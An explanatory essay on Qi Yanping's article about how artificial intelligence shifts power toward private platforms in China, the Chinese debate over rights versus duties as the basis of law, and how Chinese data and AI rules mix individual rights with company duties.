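# Qi Yanping on how artificial intelligence changes the settings in which law operates

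## The article, its author and the legal ideas it starts from

In 2018 the Chinese legal scholar Qi Yanping (齐延平) published 论人工智能时代法律场景的变迁, "On the Changes of Legal Scenes in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", in issue 4 of *Legal Science* (法律科学), the journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. The article is about how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the social conditions under which law works. The English version, *Changes of Legal Scenarios in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 15 March 2022 in a special issue of *Frontiers of Law in China* (volume 17, issue 1, pages 67 to 87). The publisher keeps the full text behind a login, so the account of the article's argument here relies only on the public abstract.

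Qi argues that AI strengthens the power of bodies other than the state and puts technical systems between people who used to deal with each other directly. In Qi's view, the main threat to freedom and rights now comes from those bodies rather than the state, and people have legal rights that they cannot make effective. Qi proposes that law should respond by weighing rights against an idea of the good and by restoring some of the importance that duties have lost to rights.

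Qi came to this subject from human rights theory and constitutional law. According to Beijing Institute of Technology's staff page *齐延平 教授*, Qi is a professor of law there and directs its research centre on technology and human rights. The books listed on the page include *Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (2002) and a study of Magna Carta (2007). The English version of the AI article instead places Qi at the law school of Shandong University and the Institute for Human Rights of China University of Political Science and Law. The staff page lists part-time posts at both universities.

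Qi also published two papers on human rights in 2018. One argues that human dignity is the basic norm of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The other is about a tension between an idea of human rights centred on the individual (个人本位) and one centred on the human species (类本位). For the second idea, the English half of the staff page uses *Gattungswesen*, Marx's word for "species-being". The concern with dignity also appears in the AI article, where Qi warns that an "Intelligent Leviathan" will go on treating the individual as an object. The AI article is the earliest paper on digital technology listed on the staff page. Later ones deal with free speech in an algorithmic society, blockchain and the pricing of data rights.

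### Legal scenes

A legal scene (法律场景) is the social setting in which law operates, meaning who holds power, how people relate to each other and what governs their conduct. The English version uses "legal scenario" for the same term. Qi's abstract does not formally define the term, but the changes it describes fall into these three categories: non-state power grows, technology comes to mediate relations between people, and a new order forms in which algorithms exist alongside law and technologies alongside ethics.

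The scene in which law operates can change while the rules stay the same. Suppose that employers replace their foremen with software that assigns shifts and scores workers, while the labour statute stays the same word for word. A lawyer who reads only the statute will miss that workers with a grievance now face a score instead of a person who could explain or reverse a decision.

Other Chinese jurists had similar ideas. In *人工智能时代的范式转移与法律变革* ("Paradigm shift and legal change in the age of AI"), Yu Chengfeng (余成峰, 2019) comes close to Qi's notion by arguing that technology is no longer only an object or a tool and now shapes the wider environment in which law operates. In the same year as Qi, Ma Changshan (马长山, 2018), in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet"), described a world in which physical and virtual space have merged, people and machines act together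 and algorithms dominate. Ma expected this to reshape the relation between rights and duties and to take the relation between power and rights in a new direction. Neither paper's abstract contains Qi's call to return to duties, which has older roots.

### Vertical and horizontal power

Vertical power runs from the state to the individual, while horizontal power runs between private parties, for instance from a company to its customers. Qi holds that horizontal power has become the major threat to freedoms and rights, which reverses the usual assumption of modern public law.

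There are good reasons for that assumption. The state makes the law, collects taxes and runs the police and the prisons, and no private body may lawfully use force on anything like that scale. Most people also cannot simply leave. Constitutions therefore divide the state's powers, bills of rights bind its officials, and administrative courts let citizens challenge what officials do. An early example of this tradition is Magna Carta, the subject of Qi's 2007 book, in which an English king accepted limits on the crown in 1215.

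The same picture is common in Chinese legal theory. In *基本法律概念的构建与诠释* ("The construction and interpretation of basic legal concepts"), Liu Yang (刘杨) observes that jurists usually read "right" and "power" as *private* right and *public* power. Liu thinks this convention is good enough for everyday discussion but hides the real difference between the two concepts. In *再论法理学的更新* ("More on the renewal of jurisprudence"), Tong Zhiwei (童之伟, 1999) even called the conflict between rights and power the most basic one in law. If "power" has its usual sense, this puts the citizen's relation to the state at the centre of the subject.

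Private law starts from a different assumption, that the parties are equals. In *权利义务四论* ("Four essays on rights and duties"), Xie Pengcheng (谢鹏程, 1992) sorted legal relations into four types: right and duty, power and responsibility, privilege and no-right, and immunity and disability. Xie wrote that relations of right and duty hold between equal subjects and belong mainly to civil law. A company that can change the terms for millions of users by altering its software does not fit this scheme well. It is formally an equal party to a contract, but it acts much like a holder of power, without automatically taking on the responsibility that Xie pairs with power.

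Qi's abstract names no particular holder of non-state power. Large technology companies are the obvious candidates, and Mei Lirun (梅立润, 2023), in *人工智能企业的权力生产及其政治影响* ("How AI companies produce power, and its political effects"), describes two ways they acquire it. Some comes from their own lead in data and algorithms, and the rest comes from the state, which relies on them for technical help in governing. Mei thinks such companies may become centres of power comparable to the state, depending on how the two compare in technical strength and how much the state relies on the companies. Mei's account is much more cautious than Qi's unqualified statement. It also blurs the distinction, because power that a company gains by working for the government is not purely horizontal.

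Law has never entirely ignored private power. Labour law, consumer law and competition law all exist because some private parties can dictate to others. The new part of Qi's claim is that private power is now a greater danger to liberty than the state.

### The Chinese dispute over rights and duties

Qi's remedy takes up a dispute that Chinese jurists began in the late 1980s over whether law rests on rights or on duties. Both positions are named with the word 本位 (*benwei*), which means the thing from which the rest takes its value. English versions translate it as "standard", and it also appears in the Chinese term for the gold standard. The rights standard (权利本位) is the view that law is built on rights and that duties exist to serve them, while the obligations standard (义务本位) is the view that law is built on duties.

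For decades the question could hardly arise, because rights themselves were suspect. Huang Tao (黃濤, 2018), in *走向個體化的權利時代* ("Toward an era of individualised rights"), traces this hostility to a 1958 essay by Zhang Chunqiao against "bourgeois right", which the *People's Daily* reprinted with an approving note. Zhang Chunqiao attacked graded wages and the appeal to material interest. Legal scholars of the period treated law as an expression of the ruling class's will, and on that view rights and duties were only that class's instruments for distributing benefits and burdens.

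The change came after the Communist Party dropped class struggle as its guiding line in 1978. At a June 1988 conference in Changchun on the basic categories of legal science, the jurist Zhang Wenxian became the best-known advocate of the rights standard. Huang adds that the idea also had other originators. Young teachers at the Southwest College of Political Science and Law had put rights at the centre of law in a 1986 conference paper.

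Zhang Wenxian (张文显, 1991) set out the theory behind this in *论法学的范畴意识、范畴体系与基石范畴* ("On category consciousness, the category system and the cornerstone categories of legal science"). He argued that every science has a cornerstone category that gives its other concepts their meaning, as surplus value does in Marx's economics. For thirty years Chinese jurists had used "class character" in that role, and had turned their discipline into a "study of class struggle". Zhang proposed rights and duties instead. Legislators distribute them, officials carry them out, and courts confirm them when they are unclear or restore them after a violation. A legal norm is a norm because it grants a right or imposes a duty. Zhang also argued that treating law as only a set of rules makes people its mere objects, whereas rights and duties always belong to somebody. This argument bears on Qi's later worry about objectification.

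The rights standard not only links rights and duties but also puts rights first, an order Zhang Wenxian defended with a historical argument. Pre-capitalist law, he wrote, stressed duties and gave little weight to rights, and its first and perhaps only value was to uphold the rule of slave owners and feudal lords. In his account, modern law starts from rights, widens people's room for choice and imposes duties in order to secure those rights. Anyone who wants to restore the obligations standard, as Qi does, has to address this association between duty-centred law and feudal rule.

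Zheng Chengliang, an ally of Zhang Wenxian, gave the sharpest formulation in a 1989 article that Huang quotes at length. Zheng held that a just society is possible only if everyone has equal and inviolable basic rights, and that duties are necessary solely to protect and realise those rights. The only legitimate reason for a legislator to impose a new duty is therefore that it benefits people's equal rights. Zheng softened this demanding test by counting groups and the public, as well as individuals, among the holders of legitimate interests.

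Lin Zhe (林喆, 1992) defended the doctrine on economic grounds, arguing in *权利本位* ("The rights standard") that a developing market economy requires it. Lin started from the young Marx's view that lawmakers do not invent law but discover and express regularities already present in social relations. This premise can also be used against Lin's conclusion. If law must follow the structure of society, and technology changes that structure, then the rights standard has to be justified again. Qi's appeal to a changed legal scene has much the same form.

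The main opponent was Zhang Hengshan. In papers from 1989 to 1992, as Huang recounts them, he argued that duty is the "centre of gravity" (重心) of law, because a right contains no compulsion of its own and achieves nothing without a duty on somebody else. In 1999 he went further and argued that duty comes *first* (义务先定论). He reasoned that law's basic value is order, that freedom is possible only within an order, and that the order rests on duties of conscience. Zhang Hengshan (张恒山, 2007) later defended that foundation in *良知义务与理性“应当”之别* ("The difference between duties of conscience and the rational 'ought'") against the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that a legal duty exists because a sanction attaches to its breach. Zhang Hengshan replied that obeying out of fear is merely prudent, and that legal duties come from the same conscience as moral ones.

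Zhang Hengshan's early argument establishes less than he wanted. Zhang Wenxian agreed that rights need duties for their enforcement. The two men disagree about whether duties *justify* rights or rights justify duties, and the need for enforcement does not settle that. The argument from conscience does address justification, but it needs a much larger moral theory to support it. Zhang Hengshan seems more persuasive when he objects that defenders of the rights standard spoke as if rights existed before law, and then defined rights as whatever the law grants.

 

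Orthodox Marxists formed a third camp and rejected both positions. According to Huang's summary, they held that rights and duties form a unity, that both serve the interests of the ruling class and the needs of the economy, and that under socialism the interests of individual, society and state basically coincide. Some of them dismissed the rights standard as an outdated Western import.

In March 1992 Xie wrote that the debate had paused for the time being. The advocates of rights had come out ahead, and Zhang Wenxian's definition of a right entered the country's most widely used jurisprudence textbook and was still in the fifth edition of 2018. Criticism continued, however. In *论法理学的更新* ("On the renewal of jurisprudence"), Tong Zhiwei (童之伟, 1998) argued that the theory rose partly because legal education had stopped for more than ten years, trained people were scarce, and reformers urgently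 needed a theory. Qi went against the prevailing doctrine in 2018 by proposing to recover the obligations standard, but only "in the sense of legal technology". The Chinese word 技术 can mean either technology or technique, and here it probably means legal technique.

### The right and the good

Qi's other proposal is to balance "rights priority" with a dimension of "kindness", which is almost certainly a translation of 善, the word Chinese philosophers use for "the good". This proposal belongs to a separate debate in political philosophy about whether principles of justice hold independently of any view about what makes a life or a community good. Liberals such as John Rawls say they do, and that the state should not impose one such view on everybody. Communitarians answer that people learn what justice is inside communities that already share some idea of the good.

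Qi contrasts rights priority with the good, which suggests that the term means the view that individual rights take precedence over ideas of the good. Other writers use the phrase more narrowly. Liu Yeshen (刘叶深), in *权利优先性的困境及其解决* ("The difficulties of the priority of rights and their solution"), defines it as the priority of rights over calculations of total social utility, and identifies its best-known expression as Ronald Dworkin's image of rights as trumps. A person may accept this narrower view but not the first, refusing to sacrifice one individual for a larger sum of welfare while still believing that rights rest on an idea of the good life.

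The rights standard and rights priority are just as separable. Zhang Wenxian defended the rights standard, but he also said that modern law serves many goods, from economic growth to social welfare and international peace. Immanuel Kant made duty the centre of his ethics but still put the right before the good. A reader can therefore accept Qi's turn to duties and reject the turn to the good, or the reverse.

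Some Chinese writers do treat the two together. *从共同体之善的定位到价值中立原则的悖论* (2018) ("From the place of the community's good to the paradox of value neutrality") argues that liberals' neutrality fails because their principles of justice can themselves be restated as a particular good. The paper grants the rights standard considerable merit and objects only to making it absolute. It also warns anyone who brings the good back into law that rights express the good of individuals, and that nobody should use the good of the community as a pretext for suppressing them.

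*Correction to the paragraph on Zhang Hengshan's early argument: the words "seems to me-independent observers the more telling one" should read "is the more telling one".*

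## How AI changes power and relations between people, according to Qi

Qi's two proposals, on duties and on the good, both depend on a diagnosis of where power now lies. Qi gives that diagnosis in four dense sentences of the abstract, which come to five premises:

1. AI combines with non-state power.
2. The combination intensifies changes in what the state does and lowers the state's central place in political life.
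3. An "Intelligent Leviathan", a power based on AI, treats the individual as an object.
4. Direct relations between people turn into relations that pass through a technical system, and a new social structure grows out of them.
5. The main threat to freedoms and rights is therefore horizontal, not vertical.

The "therefore" is a reconstruction, since Qi doesn't state how one claim leads to the next. It is also the weakest point in the argument. If private power grows, it becomes more dangerous than it was, but it may still be less dangerous than the state. To reach the conclusion, Qi also needs to claim either that the state's power has shrunk or that law restrains the state far better than it restrains companies.

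### The Intelligent Leviathan

In 1651, Thomas Hobbes named the sovereign state Leviathan, after a biblical sea monster. He argued that people hand their power to one man or one assembly in return for peace and protection, and that each of them counts as an author of whatever the sovereign does. Qi uses the name for a power that has no such founding agreement. Someone who taps "agree" on a phone accepts a company's terms but hardly authorises the company to govern.

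Chinese writers disagree about whom Leviathan now stands for. *人工智能时代的国家权力困境* ("The predicament of state power in the age of artificial intelligence") describes a "digital Leviathan", arising from digital giants with close ties to capital, that threatens the state's position as the only centre of power. Luo Biliang (罗必良, 2025), in *利维坦* ("Leviathan"), uses the word as Hobbes did, for the state, and follows the state from early farming to AI. One of Luo's examples is the 2023 Asian Games in Hangzhou, where the organising committee's software merged the health codes, spending records and movements of three million spectators into digital profiles. The software could predict dangerous crowding and send discount coupons to draw people elsewhere.

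This is a mild case with a good purpose, preventing a crush, but it still shows what treating a person as an object can mean in practice: the software predicts and steers people without giving them reasons or a chance to offer their own. However, the operator was the organiser of a public event, not a technology company pursuing its own ends. Objectification depends on the technique and can occur under either kind of power, so it doesn't support the claim that the horizontal kind is worse.

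### Technology between people

In a human-technology-human relation, people deal with each other through a technical system, rather than with the machine itself. Letters and telephones have long connected people too, and Qi does not explain in the abstract what makes this relation new. The difference is probably that a telephone passes on what the caller says, while an algorithm can choose who meets whom, what each of them sees and what the meeting costs.

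In Qi's account, the new order pairs older sources of order with newer ones: state with non-state power, law with algorithms, and ethics with technologies. People can still do what a law forbids and argue about it in court afterwards, whereas an algorithm can make the act impossible or change its price. Ethics enters technology through design, for example when an engineer decides how late a delivery can be before it counts as a failure.

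The abstract does not say which member of a pair prevails when they conflict. For law and algorithms, China's Supreme People's Court has given the law priority on pricing. It issued an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, and Xinhua (2026), in *法治护航* ("The rule of law as escort"), reports that a business is liable for the harm if its algorithm sets unreasonably different prices for the same product.

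### An illustration: the courier

The following example is not Qi's. A restaurant used to send out its own courier. The owner gave the instructions and paid the wage, and a customer whose soup arrived cold complained to the owner or the courier. Now a delivery platform's algorithm offers the order to a courier, sets the route and a thirty-minute limit, calculates the pay and deducts money for lateness.

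One evening the lift in a customer's building is out of order, so the courier climbs eighteen floors and arrives nine minutes late. The customer, who has been watching a countdown on a phone, gives two stars. The software deducts part of the courier's fee and offers the courier fewer orders the next day. The customer meant to complain about cold soup and didn't know the rating would cost the courier money. No one at the company decided to punish the courier or knows about the lift.

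Courier and customer still meet at the door, but what each can do to the other now depends on the software. The company has more control than the restaurant owner had, although none of its staff gives the courier an order. This fits Qi's description well. It also makes three ordinary legal categories hard to apply:

- **Employer.** Labour law commonly looks at who directs the work. The courier chooses when to log in, which looks like self-employment, but the software directs almost every minute after that. The company can reply that it only matches couriers with orders.
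- **Contract.** The courier agreed to the company's terms. If those terms let the company change the pay formula overnight, and the courier cannot see the formula, the agreement shows little about what the courier accepted.
- **Fault.** Suppose the courier runs a red light to meet the limit and injures a cyclist. The courier broke the rule, the company set the limit, and the algorithm may have shortened it after other couriers ran the same light.

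Ma Changshan wrote about this kind of difficulty in 2018, saying that conduct mixing humans and machines makes causation more complex. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion offers a starting point. According to Fang Jianzhong (方建中, 2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* ("Using the courts to fasten AI's seat belt"), the court keeps fault as the basis of liability and divides responsibility by each party's fault and technical control. It also bars companies from using the supposed neutrality of technology to avoid responsibility. The opinion mainly concerns matters such as face-swapping, price discrimination and self-driving cars, but the same reasoning would also apply to the company that sets the courier's time limit. Fang concedes that the standard for determining fault still needs work. The old categories are under strain, but courts can still adapt them.

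### Does private power displace the state?

The courier's case supports Qi's claim that private power is growing, but it doesn't show what happens to state power in the meantime. In *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, Ji Weidong finds that the Chinese state is gaining power in some ways and losing it in others.

Some of Ji's evidence supports Qi's view. Ji compares online platforms to the East India Company, a private body with some of the powers of a sovereign. Sesame Credit, a scoring system under the technology group Alibaba, affected whether people could rent a car, stay in a hotel or buy insurance. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court signed an agreement with Sesame Credit, hoping to use data on people's assets, spending and whereabouts to enforce judgments.

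The court's agreement can also be read as a gain for the state, since it gave a state body a new means of coercion. Ji then describes how the state regained power. In 2020 Beijing tightened its legal control over the large platforms. During the pandemic, officials confined people using red health codes and pop-up warnings on phones, which Ji likens to electronic shackles. Official bodies also promoted a "sovereign blockchain", a shared digital ledger that keeps state supervision in a technology whose inventors wanted no central authority.

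Ji calls the state that emerges from this the "Algorithmic Leviathan". The term resembles Qi's, but Ji mainly uses it for the sovereign state, made stronger by digital technology. Ji sees sovereignty reviving and retreating at the same time. During the Shanghai lockdown of 2022, for example, residents organised their own food supplies and testing. Ji worries most here about a possible alliance of states and platforms, which would leave individuals much less room to choose.

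Other work also suggests that the state and technology companies strengthen each other. Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, find that digital technology has greatly expanded both commercial forces and state power. *人工智能时代的国家权力困境* observes that most states try to tame the digital giants but find it hard to resist colluding with them. Cheng (2025) studied how the Chinese state invests in AI firms, regulates them and buys their products, and found that local governments steer firms towards the central government's aims largely through financial support rather than commands. This is a change in the state's methods, as Qi expects, but the state has not obviously lost its central place. Cheng also found limits to the alliance. Legal and institutional rules restrict the sharing of government data, and firms often have reasons to use other data.

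The Chinese article's date does not excuse the omission. Qi published it in 2018, before the health codes and the campaign against the platforms, but the English version appeared in March 2022, after both had begun, and its abstract still names horizontal power "instead of vertical state power" as the major threat.

A better defence of Qi rests on how little restrains technology companies' power, rather than on how strong that power is. Yang Jian (杨建, 2022), in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构* ("Taking the social structure of personal information protection seriously"), points out that a technology company's policies can govern people much as laws do, but legally they remain a private party's decisions about its own property. A legislature must publish its rules in advance and make them clear and consistent, while nobody holds a company to the same standard. Yang's example is Facebook, which blocked news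 in Australia in 2021 while the government was preparing a law against its interests. In Yang's account, the government then went back to negotiating.

This argument could support Qi's conclusion, because a weaker but unconstrained power may threaten freedom more than a stronger, constrained one. But it works only if the limits on the state hold, and Yang doubts that they do. Yang argues that AI has disproportionately increased the government's ability to know and control, and that automation removes the delays that legal procedures deliberately impose on governments as a safeguard.

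According to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, advanced AI could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state with overwhelming powers of surveillance, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private actors whom AI has made powerful. Qi's diagnosis covers only the second danger. The evidence from China supports the claim that private power has become a major threat, but not that it has replaced the state as the main one.

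### A new structure, or the old one working differently?

Qi holds that technology that mediates between people is producing a new social structure. Yang argues more cautiously that AI has not visibly dissolved the framework of common life or its values, but has changed how they work in practice. For example, governments still need the consent of the people, but digital tools make it easier to plan and arrange how people give it.

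Yang does not present this as a reply to Qi and does not name Qi in the text or notes. Yang mainly criticizes writers who ask how humans should relate to AI and whether it will surpass or replace them. Yang instead wants to study relations between people under the impact of AI, with AI as the medium, which is very close to Qi's human-technology-human relation. Their remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Yang also writes in places of AI "reshaping" the social structure.

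The difference still matters for the remedy. In the courier's case there is still a worker, a customer and a business, but decisions pass between them differently. On Yang's cautious view, lawmakers could respond by giving couriers access to the pay formula and a person to hear their appeals. Qi wants to correct the rights standard itself, and a change in how the old structure works seems too small to justify that.

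Part of Yang's case is now dated. In 2022 Yang put the intelligence of AI at about the level of bacteria and saw no realistic prospect of human-like AI for fifty years. Chen Bin (陈彬, 2026), in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* ("Experts discuss the legal problems of the AI age"), reports that Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, says AI is increasingly a system that acts in the world rather than just a tool for processing information. Mallet (2026) goes further and treats some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. If Mallet is right, Qi's scheme also needs revision, because it assumes that only humans hold power through the technology.

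### Automated administration: Qi's 2025 article

Qi (2025), in *行政法治的数智化法理* ("The Digitization of Jurisprudence of Administrative Rule of Law"), turns to the state's own use of AI and predicts that digital technology will dominate both administrative power and citizens' rights. Qi describes a move from face-to-face administration to "interface administration", in which citizens deal with a screen instead of an official across a counter. This is another case of the human-technology-human relation, here between citizen and state.

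Qi views automated enforcement surprisingly favourably. The 2018 article warns of a power that makes people into objects, while Qi now writes that taking the person out of enforcement suits the long development of the rule of law from subjective to objective decisions. The two views are compatible if the person removed is the official, whose moods and favourites could affect decisions. But a system that cannot play favourites may also be unable to take account of an unusual excuse, which was the courier's problem with the lift. Qi sets three conditions, all based on lawful procedure and substantive justice. The systems must be safe and trustworthy, the graded scales that turn circumstances into penalties must have a scientific basis, and society must agree to let algorithms apply administrative law.

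The 2025 article does not withdraw the claim about horizontal power. It is about administrative law, and so about vertical power, and its abstract does not compare the state with private companies. But it makes the earlier contrast harder to maintain, because if technology dominates citizens' rights inside the state's own procedures, the vertical relation is not safe either.

Qi also holds that automation has not broken, and must not break, the principle that the subjects of administrative law are human-based or the principle that responsibility rests on free will. Qi therefore does not advocate legal personhood for AI, and the abstract of the 2018 article does not propose it either. The term "Intelligent Leviathan" refers to a kind of power, not to an entity that could hold rights and duties.

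The appeal to free will is a problem when the technology dominates an official's decisions, because the official may not really have chosen the penalty and the software has no free will. Sun and Xiao cite a solution from administrative law, in which agencies remain responsible because they set the rules that companies or technicians then put into code. Mei is less hopeful and expects errors, opaque algorithms and a chain of people passing on the blame to separate power from responsibility.

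## Why Qi wants law to rely more on duties and the good

Qi makes two proposals in response to the growth of private power. The first is to restore the obligations standard "in the sense of legal technology", to correct the rights standard and cure what the English abstract calls "rights disability". The second is to balance the priority of rights with a dimension of the good. The first proposal concerns how legislators write rules that protect people, and the second concerns what those rules should aim at.

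### Rights disability

The abstract uses the term "rights disability" without defining it. Judging by the rest of the argument, it means that the law grants people a right, but they cannot obtain what the right promises, or a remedy for its breach, because the other party controls the information, the technology or the terms. The term does not cover people who could use a right but don't bother to.

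Rights disability differs from having no right. If the law lets a bank reject applicants without giving reasons, they have no right to an explanation, and a legislator can fix that by granting one. In a case of rights disability, the law already grants the right, and adding another of the same kind may change nothing.

Rights disability also differs from the violation of a right, because it can exist where nobody has broken a rule. If a neighbour builds a fence across someone's garden, the owner can see the fence, knows who built it and can sue. But a company can answer all of a person's requests exactly as the law requires and still leave that person no better off.

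The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld also used "disability" as a technical term, meaning the lack of a legal power to change someone's legal position. Liu Yang, who reworks Hohfeld's scheme for Chinese law, includes "no-right" (无权利) and "no-power" (无权力) among eight basic concepts. Both describe something that the law itself withholds, so neither covers Qi's term, which describes a gap between the law and what people can do with it.

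### An illustration: the rejected loan

In an invented case, a hairdresser uses an app to apply for a loan of 20,000 yuan to refit a shop, and the app rejects the application four seconds later. One reason is that a data supplier has confused the hairdresser with a namesake who missed a payment. The other is that the lender's model lowers the score of anyone who has moved house in the past year, as the hairdresser has.

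The hairdresser consented to the use of the data by ticking a box that covered everything, and refusing would have ended the application. Reading the terms more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because nobody could guess from a list of data types that moving house would count against them.

The hairdresser then asks for an explanation, and the lender replies that the overall score was too low. That answer is true but useless, and a list of several hundred variables with their weights would be no better. A specific answer that mentioned the missed payment would help, because the hairdresser could show that it was someone else's. But it wouldn't help with the house move, which really happened. The hairdresser would have to show that the model is unfair to people who move, and a single rejection can't prove that.

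If the hairdresser complains to customer service, the lender runs the same model on the same data and gets the same result. A lawsuit would cost too much for a loan of this size, and winning might bring only a better explanation, because the hairdresser has no right to a loan.

Suppose that 10,000 of the year's applicants would repay their loans. Of these, 1,000 have recently moved, and the model rejects 300 of them. It rejects 900 of the other 9,000. The model therefore rejects 30% of reliable borrowers who have moved, compared with 10% of the rest. A right to information about one's own case, however well it works, would not show the hairdresser this pattern. The lender has the data to look for it, and this is the best argument for Qi's return to duties.

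Suppose the law instead requires the lender to test the model regularly, record the data behind each decision and have an employee review any rejection that an applicant disputes. Testing reveals the gap, and the lender stops counting house moves. The record lets the reviewer trace the missed payment to the namesake. The hairdresser gets the loan, and so do later applicants who have moved and never learn there was a problem.

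The lender also doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate the 30%, perhaps by lending to a small random sample of those the model would reject, which costs money. A test finds only the gaps that someone decided to look for, and a busy reviewer may approve whatever the model did. If the lender owes these duties only to a regulator, the hairdresser cannot enforce them.

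### Duties as a legal technique

Replacing rights with duties changes who has to act first, even though a duty that a lender owes to an applicant is also the applicant's right. With a right to complain, nothing happens until the applicant notices a problem and pursues it. If the lender has a duty to test, it must do so even when no one complains, and the lender, which has the data, has to find the evidence.

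If this is what Qi means by "legal technology", the proposal is fairly modest. Zheng Chengliang, one of the sharpest defenders of the rights standard, accepted new duties that serve people's equal rights, and the lender's duties would meet that condition. Qi would be correcting legislators' habit of answering each new problem with a new right, without changing the doctrine's foundation.

Qi's later work appears to go further. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (宋保振、赵强, 2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* ("Foundations and expansion of digital law research in China"), cite Qi's 2022 article 数智化社会的法律调控 ("Legal regulation of the digital and intelligent society") for the view that law should turn from granting rights and remedies to imposing responsibilities and duties. The loan case doesn't support such a complete turn, since the review that caught the wrong record happened only because the hairdresser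 could dispute the rejection.

Song and Zhao describe scholars who would strengthen rights instead. Some want to restrain platforms by making citizens' existing rights more effective, and others want a right to an explanation of algorithms so that companies can't use automated decisions to avoid responsibility. If the problem is that rights are hard to use, the obvious response is to make them easier to use. That would probably be enough for the wrong record, but duties have a clear advantage for the unfair treatment of people who move, because the evidence is spread across thousands of cases.

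The American legal scholar Jack Balkin writes in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* that technology mediates relationships of power between people, an idea very close to Qi's human-technology-human relation. Balkin treats companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of trust like those of doctors and lawyers, and compares some harms from algorithms to a nuisance such as pollution. He uses these comparisons to explain why a company should owe a duty and to whom, which Qi's abstract does not explain.

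### Rights and duties in Chinese rules

China's legislators already use both methods. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has one chapter on individuals' rights and another on the duties of those who process their data. Later rules phrase most protections as duties of the provider. The last row of the table covers the 2026 rules on human-like interactive AI, such as companion chatbots. It describes the draft that the Cyberspace Administration published for comment in December 2025.

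| Rules | What individuals can do | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Withdraw consent; see, correct and delete data; demand an explanation of an important automated decision; refuse a decision made only by machine | Assess the risks before using automated decisions; keep the assessment for three years; audit compliance |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) | Switch off personalised recommendations; complain to the provider | Review models, data and results regularly; explain major effects on users; protect platform workers' pay and rest |
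| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | See, correct and delete their data; complain to the authorities | Use lawful training data; stop illegal output; act against users who break the law |
| Draft rules on human-like interactive AI (December 2025) | Leave the service easily; delete their conversations | Watch for emotional dependence; remind users to pause after two hours; have a person take over if a user talks of suicide |

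Under Article 24 of the 2021 law, the hairdresser could demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by machine. Article 55 would require the lender to assess the risks beforehand, whether or not anyone complained, which is the technique Qi recommends. However, the law doesn't specifically require the lender to compare rejection rates among reliable borrowers, so an assessment could miss the unfairness to people who move. The 2022 rules fit the courier in the earlier example better because they expressly cover algorithms that dispatch work.

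There is no evidence that Qi influenced any of these texts. The European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation had already combined individual rights with impact assessments.

### Who enforces the duties?

If people are too weak to use their rights, someone else, usually the state, has to make companies perform their duties. This fits badly with Qi's claim that the state is losing its central place, because a weaker state is less able to enforce those duties.

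A strong state also creates risks. Dai Jitao, in *The State's Obligation to Guarantee Human Rights in the Digital Age*, gives the state the main responsibility for protecting rights, but thinks it is also more likely to violate them in the digital age, and in less visible ways. Zhang Aijun and Sun Yuxun (张爱军、孙玉寻, 2021), in *算法权力及其国家能力形塑的主体透视* ("Algorithmic power and how it shapes state capacity"), find that the state's algorithmic power tends to expand, that capital seeks profit by allying with political power, and that the public becomes passive and dependent under both. They want political limits on the state and fair regulation of capital.

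The best reply is that the law shouldn't rely on a single enforcer. Under Article 69 of the 2021 law, a company whose data processing harms someone must pay damages unless it proves it wasn't at fault. Article 70 lets prosecutors, consumer organisations and bodies that the Cyberspace Administration chooses sue when a company harms many people. These provisions would help people like the hairdresser, who can't investigate a model alone. But prosecutors belong to the state, and a state agency chooses some of the other bodies, so individuals still need their own right to sue. Qi's abstract doesn't include this reply.

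Yang adds that technology companies and the government both have a duty to win back the public's trust. This usefully corrects any version of the obligations standard that binds only companies.

### Can duties be turned on citizens?

A duty on a company can restrict its users. Kong Xiangwen (孔祥稳), in *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思* ("Public-law reflections on how online platforms' content is regulated"), explains how this happens with online speech. Officials lack the technology and staff to police everything that people post, so they make platforms do it. The law is vague about which content is illegal and how thoroughly platforms must check. As the rules tighten, users may hold back lawful speech. And because a platform's decision looks like a private matter, the limits that public law puts on officials don't apply to it.

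The same thing can happen when the aim is to protect users. Under the draft on human-like AI, a provider would have to monitor how users feel to watch for emotional dependence. The 2023 measures also require providers to restrict users who break the law, keep records and report them to the authorities.

Qi would restore the obligations standard only as a legal technique, which suggests that duties should fall on those who control the technology and should serve the people subject to it. Duties limited in this way would not support the general demand for obedience that critics of duty-centred law fear. But this limit is an interpretation, because the abstract doesn't say who should bear the duties. Kong gives a more definite answer, proposing to improve the legal duty to check content and to make duties safer by also requiring platforms to respect users' basic rights.

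### The dimension of the good

A duty to test also needs a standard for passing. The lender's test shows rejection rates of 30% and 10%, but not whether the lender may accept that gap because counting house moves saves money. Rights alone don't easily settle this, since nobody has a right to a loan. An idea of the good could settle it, such as the view that a good society doesn't penalise people for moving to find work.

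The English abstract apparently translates 善 as "kindness", which hides this point, because the lender's kindness to one hairdresser would solve nothing. Some Chinese translations of Rawls translate "the right" as 权利, the ordinary word for rights, which may explain why Qi contrasts the good with "rights priority".

Free speech cases in the United States give Qi's argument stronger support. In *算法与言论* ("Algorithms and speech"), Zuo Yilu (左亦鲁) describes how large companies resist regulation by arguing that an algorithm's results are their speech. The courts accepted this argument in the cases Zuo examines. The right to free speech, which once protected citizens against the state, now also protects powerful companies from regulation.

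Law may not need an idea of the good to solve this. Zuo also describes an approach that starts from the audience instead of the speaker. A court could then weigh users' interest in receiving information against the company's claim, and still reason in terms of rights. Ma expects new ideas of justice for data, code and algorithms, which could provide a standard for the lender's test without a shared view of the good life. Qi needs to show why justice is not enough, but doesn't do so in the abstract.

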